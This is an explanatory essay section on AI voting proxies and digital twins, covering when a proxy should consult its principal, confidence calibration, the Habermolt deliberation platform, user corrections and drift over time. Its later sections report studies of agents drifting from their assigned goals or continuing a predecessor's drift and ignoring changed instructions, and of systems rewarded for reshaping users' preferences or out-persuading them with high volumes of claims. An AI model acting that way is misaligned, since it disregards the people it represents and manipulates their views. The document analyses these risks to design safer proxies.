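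*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version of the rule. For each possible question, the software estimates how much the user's answer would improve the final decision on average. It asks the question with the highest estimated improvement if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise it acts.

This rule can reject informative questions. Suppose the proxy estimates a 70 per cent chance that Irene opposes closing the old town to cars. Asking her directly would remove an expected loss of 3 and add a loss of 1, so it is worthwhile. Asking whether she owns a car might move the estimate to 85 or 55 per cent. The proxy would vote against the closure in either case, so the answer would not change this vote. It might still help with later votes on parking, which the calculation ignores.

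Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It had a clear advantage in a test that mixed decisions of different importance, where naming the right animal earned 1 point and the right disease 10. When the penalty per question was very small, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold, which treats both decisions alike.

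Any rule of this kind works poorly for votes, because a single vote rarely changes the result. Suppose the wrong referendum result would do Irene 1,000 units of harm, interrupting her would do 1 unit, and her vote decides one referendum in 10,000. A wrong vote then does her 0.1 units of harm on average, so her proxy would never interrupt her to ask. Every other proxy in town would reach the same conclusion, and an error they all shared could decide the referendum. A city that wants accurate votes would have to decide for itself how much harm to assign to misrepresenting a citizen, rather than let each proxy work it out from the vote's effect on the result.

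### When a proxy is too sure of itself

The consultation rule works only if the proxy's confidence is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. A proxy that always reports 95 per cent confidence but is right only 75 per cent of the time will never ask if the threshold is 90 per cent. Based on its reported confidence, the expected loss is 0.5 per decision (5 per cent of 10), but the actual average loss is 2.5. Irene would be better off if the proxy asked her every time, because she would then lose only 1 per decision.

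Untrained models can be about this overconfident. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reactions to readers' comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site. The models received 3 to 72 of a user's earlier likes and dislikes and predicted the next one. The researchers used the probability a model gave its answer as its confidence. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted predictions into ten bands by confidence, measured the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averaged the gaps.

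| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's past share of likes | 59.0% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 49.1% | 66.3% | 64.8% | 0.165 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 0.200 |
| Ministral 3 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 73.0% | 64.3% | 0.009 |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 78.3% | 66.2% | 0.006 |

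Before fine-tuning, the larger model was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. It was also less accurate than always predicting a like, which would have been right 61 per cent of the time. It was more accurate than the smaller model but worse calibrated, so choosing a proxy's base model by accuracy alone could make its consultation rule less reliable.

Fine-tuning on other users' reactions almost eliminated the calibration error for the 783 test users, who had contributed nothing to the training. Irene might therefore not need a long record of corrected votes before her proxy's confidence became useful. But the training and the test involved the same kind of decision on the same website. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models' estimates of their own reliability become less accurate when the questions change,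 as they would from one referendum to the next.

Good calibration also doesn't reduce the number of questions by itself. The fine-tuned model's average confidence was about 75 per cent, so with a threshold of 90 per cent it would presumably ask about most decisions. A proxy that gives every prediction 75 per cent confidence, and is right 75 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated but would ask every time. To ask Irene fewer questions, it has to distinguish the predictions that are very likely to be right from the rest.

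*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule for when a digital twin should consult its principal, using 88 people who answer surveys for pay. The twins ran on GPT-4o and learned from each person's answers to 25 demographic questions and three short surveys. A twin answered a new question only if the model gave its prediction a probability above 75 per cent, a threshold the researchers had chosen by experiment. Otherwise it left the question to the person. The twins answered 51 per cent of the questions.

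The participants later answered the questions the twins had answered, without first seeing the twins' answers. On a 7-point scale, the twins were off by an average of 0.97 points on these questions, compared with 1.47 for their hidden predictions on the questions they had left to people. The confidence figures therefore helped separate easy questions from hard ones.

As probabilities, though, the twins' confidence figures were much too high, averaging 88.8 per cent. If 88.8 per cent of the answers had been exactly right, the average error couldn't have exceeded 0.67 points, even if every miss had been by the maximum of 6. If a typical miss was 2 points, about half of the answers were wrong. An error of one point may be harmless in a survey but can turn a weak yes into a no in a vote.

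Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so a developer has to ask the model in words how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* objects that the reply is just more generated text, since a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. That is a little too dismissive, given the results in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024). It found that models given short personas predicted people's preferences unreliably overall, but that predictions with high stated certainty were right about 80 per cent of the time, which is still below the 90 per cent threshold in the example.

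A model may also be overconfident in its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer they had given than in the same answer from a user, largely regardless of whether it was correct. One easy experiment would be to show the model the proxy's draft vote as someone else's guess and use its confidence in that guess, which may be less inflated.

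### Correcting the confidence

Developers can also adjust the confidence figures from outside the model. Temperature scaling divides a model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and the developer chooses that constant using questions whose answers are known. For a choice between two options, dividing by about 2.7 turns 95 per cent into 75 per cent and 99 per cent into 85 per cent. The proxy's predictions stay the same, but it would need an original confidence of about 99.7 per cent to act without asking.

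Conformal prediction uses known answers to produce a shortlist that contains the right option with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) adds a second step, in which the software picks one option from the shortlist if it can certify the choice as reliable, and otherwise abstains or passes the decision on. This would suit a ballot with 24 projects, because Irene can choose from a shortlist of two much faster than from all 24. However, such guarantees usually hold on average, for cases similar to those used to set them, so they could hold for the town as a whole but fail for people with unusual views.

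An overconfident proxy never asks the questions that would reveal its overconfidence, so it has to ask occasionally even when it is sure. One way to do this is through the practice guesses that Schneier and Sanders suggest in their AI Frontiers excerpt. Twenty such checks are quite informative. A proxy that is right 95 per cent of the time will make four or more mistakes in 20 checks less than 2 per cent of the time, whereas one that is right 75 per cent of the time will do so about 77 per cent of the time.

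Irene loses 1 unit each time she checks the proxy before a real vote, but the check prevents any error it was about to make. If the proxy is right 75 per cent of the time, a check saves her 2.5 units on average, so even the first one is worthwhile. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, 20 checks leave her 10 units worse off overall, which seems a reasonable loss for finding out how accurate it is.

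### Choosing among questions

A rule that works well for one decision can still lead an agent to ask far too many questions over a week. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited agents to between one and three questions per task. They counted each question as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, for example because the user had already answered it or the agent could look up the answer.

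Across eight models and four kinds of customer service, these limits reduced the attention required of users by 36 to 73 per cent, while the agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. A rule adapted from Dong and colleagues required slightly more attention than unlimited questions did and earned less reward. The rule depends on the model's estimate of what an answer is worth, which may explain why a crude limit worked better here.

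Zhang and colleagues then had the software check each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13 per cent, with little loss of reward. For Irene's proxy, the check could block a question about whether she ever drives into the old town, because her file already has the answer, but allow one about whether she would accept a closure with an exemption for badge holders. However, another model simulated the users in these tests, and real people may ignore a question or answer a different one.

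Irene may also have several agents. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that share one person's attention, with separate costs for notifying the person, for answering, and for waiting. They show that an agent's own uncertainty doesn't determine when it should ask. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. If the vote on the old town closes tonight and the electricity contract runs for another month, Irene should see the question about the vote first, even if the electricity agent is less sure.

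In 864 invented cases, one method for coordinating agents reduced total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules. The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the system can estimate its own chance of finding an answer without help. It also needs one controller for all the agents, which a person won't have if their voting proxy and shopping agent come from competing companies.

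### How Habermolt works

Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues described in May 2026, combines interviews and later correction with a weak form of consultation. By then its 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Users either create an agent on the platform or connect one that runs elsewhere.

Each agent works from the memory file it compiles in interviews. Its user sets a "heartbeat", which is how often the agent looks for new deliberations. At each heartbeat, the agent reviews the open questions and joins the deliberations where it judges its memory sufficient. It writes an opinion, ranks the group's candidate statements, and may propose a statement of its own. The user needn't know that the deliberation exists. Users can also send their agents to a particular deliberation, in which case the agent first interviews them about that topic.

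The model is instructed to write that the user has no clear position if the memory contains no clear signal. This is somewhat like a consultation rule, but the model applies it without a stated probability, a measure of how serious an error would be, or a way to ask a quick question.

The Schulze method, a voting rule based on pairwise majorities, selects one winning statement from each deliberation. Those majorities can form a cycle. Suppose nine agents rank statements A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

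The Schulze method also counts indirect wins through chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is that of its weakest majority. A beats B directly with a strength of 6, while B beats A through C with a strength of 5. A also beats C through B with a strength of 6, while C beats A directly with a strength of 5, so A wins.

Deliberations run continuously rather than in rounds. When an agent adds a statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents next review it, and recalculates the winner. It also recalculates the winner when a user edits an opinion or ranking. A model scores each recent action by a user's agent that the user hasn't reviewed, based on the risk that it misrepresents them. A weekly email shows the user the highest-scoring action and links to the page where they can change it.

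This safeguard can detect an opinion that contradicts the memory file but not an error in the file itself, because the model compares each action with the file. If Irene's mother has changed clinics and the file still mentions the old town, an opinion based on the Thursday drives will look safe.

### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues had no record of what users would have said themselves, so they measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were. Software represented each text's meaning as a list of numbers and compared the lists, with identical texts scoring 1. The 766 opinions that Habermolt's agents wrote without consulting anyone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the same four words.

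The 107 opinions from agents that ran outside the platform were just as similar (0.747), although these agents probably used a wider range of models. The similarity therefore seems more likely to come from defaults that most models share than from one company's model.

Longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive. The length of an agent's profile had a slightly positive correlation (0.15) with its opinion's similarity to the others, whereas a negative one would have been better. The twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) likewise gained almost no accuracy from hundreds of extra answers. Length may also be a poor measure of how much relevant information a profile contains. In that extreme deliberation, Low and colleagues counted a memory of 200 characters as substantial, but that is about two sentences and would rarely cover the topic.

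The comparison with interviews is only suggestive, because thirty-three opinions is a small sample and people who send an agent to a particular debate may hold stronger or more unusual views than other users. Low and colleagues also acknowledge that diversity is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, since a set of opinions can be varied and still be wrong. A more informative test would be to ask a random group of users for their own opinions and compare them with what their agents had already written.

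### Ten ways to reach one statement

Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten deliberations. The judges were two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each agent, a judge read the agent's profile and opinion, then chose between a method's statement and a baseline that a model had written in a single step. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two statements swapped places. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

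| How the statement came about | Preferred to baseline (GPT / Claude) | Actionable, 1–5 (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| One model call (baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One call, asked to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One call, asked for the strongest position | 42% / 71% | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Agents write and rank, Schulze (Habermolt) | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| The same rankings, Bradley–Terry | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
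| Model writes varied options, agents rank | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Model writes strong positions, agents rank | 14% / 23% | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Options based on each agent's opinion, agents rank | 20% / 37% | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| The same options, judge picks the most acceptable | 23% / 42% | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| The same options, most contentious wins | 13% / 11% | 1.9 / 1.2 |

Replacing Schulze with Bradley–Terry made little difference. Bradley–Terry gives each statement a strength score, chosen so that the scores best explain which statements beat which others. Both judges rated Habermolt's method the most representative, but its statements were vague. Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how representative a statement is and how actionable it is, and that agents don't identify the most specific statements as their own.

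That conclusion depends heavily on the judge. GPT chose the specific statement over the baseline for only 26 per cent of agents, while Claude chose it for 87 per cent. By Claude's judgments, the specific statement was nearly as representative as Habermolt's and far more actionable, so there was hardly any trade-off. Habermolt's statements had also developed over weeks, while most of the others came from a single pass. No users rated the statements, and both judges worked from the agents' profiles, so a statement could score well by matching a profile that misrepresents its user.

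### Few people correct their agents

Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of Habermolt's own agents, 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests in its post that nobody bothers to check an agent when the outcome won't change anything. Binding votes might attract more attention, but only 2 per cent of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot, even though they had money at stake.

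Users told their agents what was wrong in only 12 exchanges, about half of them after a reminder email. Some users softened claims that were too strong, for instance by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a consideration that the agent had left out, and one asked for simpler language.

The first two complaints may come from the platform's own instructions, which require the opinion to open with a clear claim, forbid phrases such as "however", and tell the model not to present both sides. Low and colleagues wanted to prevent bland, balanced summaries, but the instructions also make it hard for an agent to express a qualified view, such as support for a closure with exemptions.

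Asking the agent to fix its own text didn't always work either. Nine exchanges ended with a saved revision, but in two of those the user had added substantial text by hand. Three others ended with the user giving up. In one of these three, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, and the agent conceded the point but kept its original conclusion in favour of world government.

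### Making correction cheaper

Correction becomes harder as a proxy becomes more useful. Suppose Irene's agent acts ten times a week and gets two actions wrong. If the weekly email includes one of those errors half of the time, it includes a quarter of all errors. If she opens one email in ten, she corrects 2.5 per cent of them. Reviewing every action would let her catch nearly all the errors, but would take so much time that she might as well take part herself.

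Low and colleagues propose prompting users more often, preferably when they are already on the platform, and escalating to them when an action carries a high risk of misrepresenting them. Escalation seems to fit what people want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) recommends agents that let users delegate work but require their approval at set points. Participants in Fell's study also initially preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission.

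It also follows from the consultation rule, if the agent asks before it acts and considers how serious an error would be as well as how likely. This works only if the model detects the risk. An overconfident model will let through the errors Irene most needs to see, so she should also be sent some actions chosen at random.

The second proposal is structured memory. Habermolt's file is a single block of text, so a user can edit it but can't trace how a line affected past opinions. Low and colleagues would divide it into separate entries, each linked to the contributions it shaped. If the Thursday drives were one entry, Irene could change it and see the six opinions that relied on it. Zhang and colleagues' software similarly stores the user's replies word for word, separately from its own summary, and links each conclusion to its evidence. This helped their agents avoid needless questions,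 though only within single tasks.

Links can show which entries the model received, but not how much each one influenced the text. Errors that come from the base model's defaults also have no entry to correct. If the file contains nothing about swimming pools and the proxy supports one anyway, Irene can only add her view after somebody notices it is missing. A short interview before the topic comes up would handle that case better than tracing.

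Finally, corrections should apply to earlier contributions. Changing a Habermolt memory affects only what the agent does next, so the user has to find and revise each earlier opinion by hand. With linked entries, the software could list the affected opinions, draft a new version of each, and let Irene approve them together. It shouldn't submit them without her approval, because the rewrites in the recorded exchanges sometimes failed to capture the user's point, and one misunderstanding could spread to every deliberation she had joined. The software would also have to distinguish cases where the proxy misread her from cases where she later changed her mind, because only a misreading means the old opinion was wrong when the proxy submitted it.

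Even this correction works only while the result is still open. Habermolt can recalculate a consensus at any time because nothing depends on it. Once a town has counted binding votes and begun to build, Irene's correction can only improve her proxy's next vote. A binding system would therefore need to notify her and wait before counting each vote, and this would help only if she read the notice.

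## How proxies and people drift apart

Suppose Irene's proxy represents her as well as any proxy could on the day she switches it on, and she then leaves it alone for five years. Divergence is the gap between what a proxy does and what its principal would choose at a given moment. Drift is the growth of that gap over time, and it has at least five sources. Irene may change her mind. The provider may replace the base model. Errors may build up in the proxy's memory. The town may vote on new issues that the proxy has no information from her about. The proxy may also change what Irene thinks, which can make the gap seem to close.

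### A frozen twin and a changing person

The simplest case is a twin that nobody updates, answering yes-or-no questions. Let *a* be its agreement with Irene at the start, and *f* the share of her views that flip each year. A flip breaks the agreement where the twin was right and restores it where the twin was wrong. If the flips are independent of the twin's errors, agreement a year later is:

*a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *f* = 0.5 + (*a* − 0.5) × (1 − 2*f*)

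Each further year shrinks the twin's lead over a coin toss by the same proportion, so:

Agreement after *t* years = 0.5 + (*a* − 0.5) × (1 − 2*f*)^*t*

If a twin starts out matching its person on 85 per cent of views, and 5 per cent of the person's views flip each year, the match falls to 81.5 per cent after one year and about 71 per cent after five. In the first year, the twin loses 4.25 points where the person abandons a view they shared, and regains 0.75 points where the person happens to switch to the twin's view.

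| Views that flip each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.3% | 81.6% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 83.6% | 78.5% | 73.3% |
| 5% | 81.5% | 70.7% | 62.2% |

Real changes of mind may not be independent of the twin's errors. If Irene mostly changes her mind on questions she never cared about, where the twin was already guessing, agreement falls more slowly than this.

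### How often people change their minds for good

The General Social Survey has interviewed some people three times, two years apart. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used 183 questions from these interviews to separate lasting changes from temporary ones. If people's answers only waver around settled views, their first and second answers should predict their third equally well. If some people really change their views, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does.

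One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If they had all been wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the difference of about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. They report rates below 1 per cent for most questions and no rate above 5 per cent.

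This count is probably too low. If 37 people had changed their minds for good and 220 were wavering, half of the waverers would have repeated their new answer by chance, and the total would also be 147 (37 + 110). Lasting changes would then come to 1.6 per cent over two years, or 0.8 per cent a year. If roughly the same correction applies to the other questions, most views change at less than 1 per cent a year and the least stable at up to about 5 per cent. The bottom row of the table would then be close to a worst case, and the top row more typical.

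Comparing only the first two answers makes lasting change look much faster than it is. About 11 per cent of people switched within two years, which would be a flip rate of nearly 6 per cent a year if every switch were lasting. But wavering lowers a twin's agreement from the first day and doesn't make it worse each year. A provider that mistook it for lasting change would expect twins to go out of date too quickly.

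One reason not to be too reassured is that Kiley and Vaisey's method can't detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction. Such shifts matter most when twins' votes are added up. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026) notes that support for legalising marijuana rose from roughly 35 per cent of American adults in 2006 to nearly 60 per cent less than ten years later. Twins frozen in 2006 would have kept voting against it. Part of the rise may have come from younger people, who would have had newer twins, but any errors among the older twins would have been in the same direction.

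Young people also change more. On some questions, including general political views, Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting change only among people aged 30 or under. A provider could therefore reasonably interview a 22-year-old more often than a 60-year-old. Three interviews over four years may also miss a lot of change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the case for stability rests on short panels and conflicts with evidence from longer ones that people change after major life transitions.

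A local vote depends on circumstances as well as attitudes. If the clinic moves out of the old town, Irene may support closing the area to cars without changing any opinion that a national survey would cover. The panel figures probably understate how fast a proxy for local politics goes out of date.

### A new model behind the same persona

Even if Irene never changes, her proxy may change overnight when its provider switches to a new base model. Her file stays the same, but the new model may process it differently, and it has its own defaults for everything the file leaves out.

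The models that Zhang and Ma tested on the vaccine question, for example, produced quite different refusal rates from the same people's data. An identical persona can therefore produce noticeably different votes depending on the model. But these models came from different developers, so we can't infer from the results how a typical upgrade to a single model would change its votes.

An unchanged accuracy figure wouldn't rule this out. Suppose the old and new models each match Irene on 75 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will disagree with each other on 37.5 per cent of questions (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). Real models share many errors, so they would probably disagree less often. Still, Irene may have spent a year finding and correcting the old model's mistakes, and the new one may make mistakes on topics she has never needed to check.

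A change of model is one of the easier sources of drift to detect, because the provider can run the old and new models on the same files and questions before switching. It could then show each principal a few of the answers that changed. The comparison doesn't show which model was right, but it directs Irene's limited attention to the questions where her answer would be most useful.

### Agents that lose their goal

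A long-running agent can also drift while its model and instructions stay the same, because the text it has to read keeps growing. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They had language models manage a fictional firm's investment portfolio. The instructions gave each agent one goal, such as maximising profit. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, low carbon emissions, but never ordered it to change course.

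The drift score compares each run with a run without pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that fitted its goal in the run without pressure, but only 60 per cent under pressure, its drift was 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with low emissions as the goal. Telling the agent that this was its only goal, and that it should ignore the other completely, reduced drift significantly in every case. With that instruction, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

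That remedy suits an investment fund better than a person. Irene cares about her mother's access to the clinic, her neighbour's asthma and her own commute, so an instruction to pursue only one of these would misrepresent her. Her proxy would also have plenty of pressure to resist. On Habermolt, for example, each agent can read all the other opinions in a deliberation. Some of what it reads may be a good reason to change its position, such as the annex with the badge exemption, so a proxy that ignored everything would also be a poor participant.

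All the models that Arike and colleagues tested date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer ones, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 quarters, while the newer models showed no more than minor fluctuations.

They then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 quarters and had each newer model take over its portfolio and record for another ten quarters. Several models that had resisted the pressure on their own now continued the drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. Switching to a better base model may therefore not repair a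 proxy if the new model treats the old one's record as a guide to what to do next.

In a longer version of the test, the agent had to favour low emissions for 32 quarters and then switch to profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most newer models invested new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks, although their instructions said to use the whole budget. Similarly, editing the memory on Habermolt changes later opinions but not earlier ones.

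Menon and colleagues also tested something close to a principal changing her mind. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they changed the goal in its original instructions to low emissions, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude mostly switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. If Irene edits one line of her file, a proxy with a long record of votes based on the old line may keep voting as before. A safer design would also tell the proxy that the line has changed, and remove or mark the votes based on the old one.

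These experiments gave agents in an invented firm one explicit goal, and newer models have since appeared. A trial in a simulated hospital suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting. We can't tell from the experiments how quickly a voting proxy would drift, but they show that a model can resist outside pressure and still follow a bad example in its own record.

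### Errors in the file and questions it doesn't cover

The file can also get worse. Suppose it contains the line "against car bans without exemptions", and each weekly update has a 2 per cent chance of dropping the last two words. The chance that they remain after a year is about 35 per cent. Low and colleagues acknowledge that Habermolt doesn't have good control over what its interviews add to memory. If the proxy also reads its own past votes, a vote based on the shortened line becomes further evidence that Irene opposes every ban. Keeping her original words, as Zhang and colleagues' software does, would let the proxy rebuild the summary from them instead of from an earlier summary.

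Even a perfect file covers only the subjects that somebody thought to ask about, and new political subjects keep coming up. Suppose the proxy is right 85 per cent of the time on subjects the file covers and 60 per cent on the rest, and that each year new subjects replace a tenth of the covered ones. After five years the file covers 59 per cent of what the town votes on, and the proxy's overall accuracy is about 75 per cent, even though Irene's views haven't changed.

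That is a bigger loss than the table's five-year loss for a person who changes 1 per cent of her views a year. The rates are invented, but the comparison seems realistic, since the twins described earlier did best when the information about a person closely matched the question. It suggests that a short interview before each new subject would help more than repeating the original interview every year. The short interview would also help with changed circumstances, because Irene could mention that the clinic had moved.

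### When the proxy changes the person

So far, Irene's opinion has been the standard for judging her proxy, even when she changes her mind for her own reasons. That standard stops working if the proxy influences what she thinks. Suppose she and her proxy disagree on 15 questions out of 100, and after reading its reasons she adopts its view on five of them. Agreement rises from 85 to 90 per cent, just as it would if the proxy had learned her original views on those five questions.

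The drift formula can include this. If, in addition to the usual flips, Irene adopts the proxy's view on a share *g* of the remaining disagreements each year, agreement moves towards (*f* + *g*) / (2*f* + *g*). With *f* at 1 per cent and *g* at 20 per cent, agreement rises from 85 per cent to about 92 per cent in five years and eventually to about 95 per cent. The proxy has learned nothing in that time, but its provider could publish the rising figure as proof that the calibration works.

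*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains how an AI system can come to influence people without anyone intending it. The standard mathematical model of a decision-maker has a set of situations, the actions available in each, the chances that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step. In the paper's version, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

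Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would score this at −100 now, but once converted he would score each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, so by the third step converting him gives a higher total than leaving him alone. They prove that, under certain conditions, such a system will change a person whenever the changed person can be pleased more on average than the original one, provided the system plans far enough ahead.

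Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably stop a system from influencing its users. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead can account for the trust users later lose. But planning far ahead also gives a system time to influence users in slower ways.

If a developer trains a twin only to predict Irene's recorded answers, the training doesn't reward it for changing her mind. But if the developer trains it on her approval, or keeps whichever version she corrects least, the twin is rewarded as much for persuading her to change her mind as for learning what she thinks.

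### How persuasive a proxy could be

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much current models can change the opinions of people who chat with them. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a model or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. In the first two studies, the models shifted opinions by 13.9 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, shifted opinions by 8.3 points.

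The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. On average, they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A model limited to human speed and message length made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Accuracy mattered less than quantity. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

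These models had instructions to persuade, whereas a proxy is supposed to report and ask. A weekly email also involves much less exposure than a 14-minute conversation. A well-behaved proxy should therefore have much less influence than the experiments show is possible. But the reasons it gives for its votes are likely to resemble what these models wrote, a fluent list of facts on subjects its principal hasn't studied.

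The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is mildly reassuring about a single conversation, but a proxy may explain itself every week for years. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the practical consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

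Even a temporary effect may be enough to sway a vote if Irene approves the proxy's choice right after reading its reasons. A waiting period might help when she reverses a position after talking to the proxy, but the follow-up came months later, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect would fade in a week.

Some influence is good. Low and colleagues point out that one of the main arguments for deliberation is that people change their views by exchanging reasons. On Habermolt, the agents exchange most of the reasons, although a user may still learn from reading the winning statement. If Irene's proxy tells her about the annex with the badge exemption and she changes her mind, it has probably helped her.

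### Which self the proxy should follow

Suppose Irene tells her proxy in January to oppose every closure of the old town. By June, after reading several of the proxy's summaries, she favours a closure. If she spent a weekend discussing the plan with her neighbours, she might want a shorter one. The proxy could follow her January instruction, her current view, or the view she would reach after deliberation.

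Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing, most of which resemble something researchers or companies already use. They conclude that every rule either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

| What the system maximises | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
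| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores objections the person had earlier |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system mustn't alter how they change | Often leaves little except doing nothing |
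| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers right | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

Following the preferences Irene had in January can protect her from her proxy's influence, and people sometimes want to bind their later selves. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks it for fast food. But the same rule would hold Irene to an instruction she gave before the clinic moved, and it doesn't always prevent influence. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him to become a poet, and he would then wish it hadn't.

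The present Irene can answer questions and object, and she must live with the result, but her proxy may have helped make her who she is. Asking her again regularly doesn't necessarily solve this because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a person whose views the system has already shaped may sincerely ask to keep them.

The deliberating Irene is appealing because she knows more. But her conclusions, like any informed preference, would depend on what she read and whom she talked to. If a proxy chose her reading and the people she talked to, it would have another way to influence her.

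For votes, the best default is probably to follow Irene's present preferences, with some protection against her own proxy. That protection could be based on ParetoUD, a rule that lets a system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Applied strictly, the rule would make a proxy abstain whenever any possible Irene objected. A looser version would let the proxy vote alone if her January instructions and her latest answers agree. If they don't, the proxy would ask her, which makes this version much less paralysing.

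She could also make binding choices on a few matters, as long as she can reverse them after a delay. None of this settles which Irene is the real one. Carroll and colleagues doubt there is a definitive answer, but observe that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

### What a correction can't reveal

It would be easier to protect Irene if the proxy's records showed why she had changed a position. Suppose the log shows that the proxy opposed the closure in March and that Irene changed this to support in June. The entry would be the same whether the proxy had misread her in March, the clinic had moved in May, or she had shared the proxy's original view until the group's consensus statement convinced her in June.

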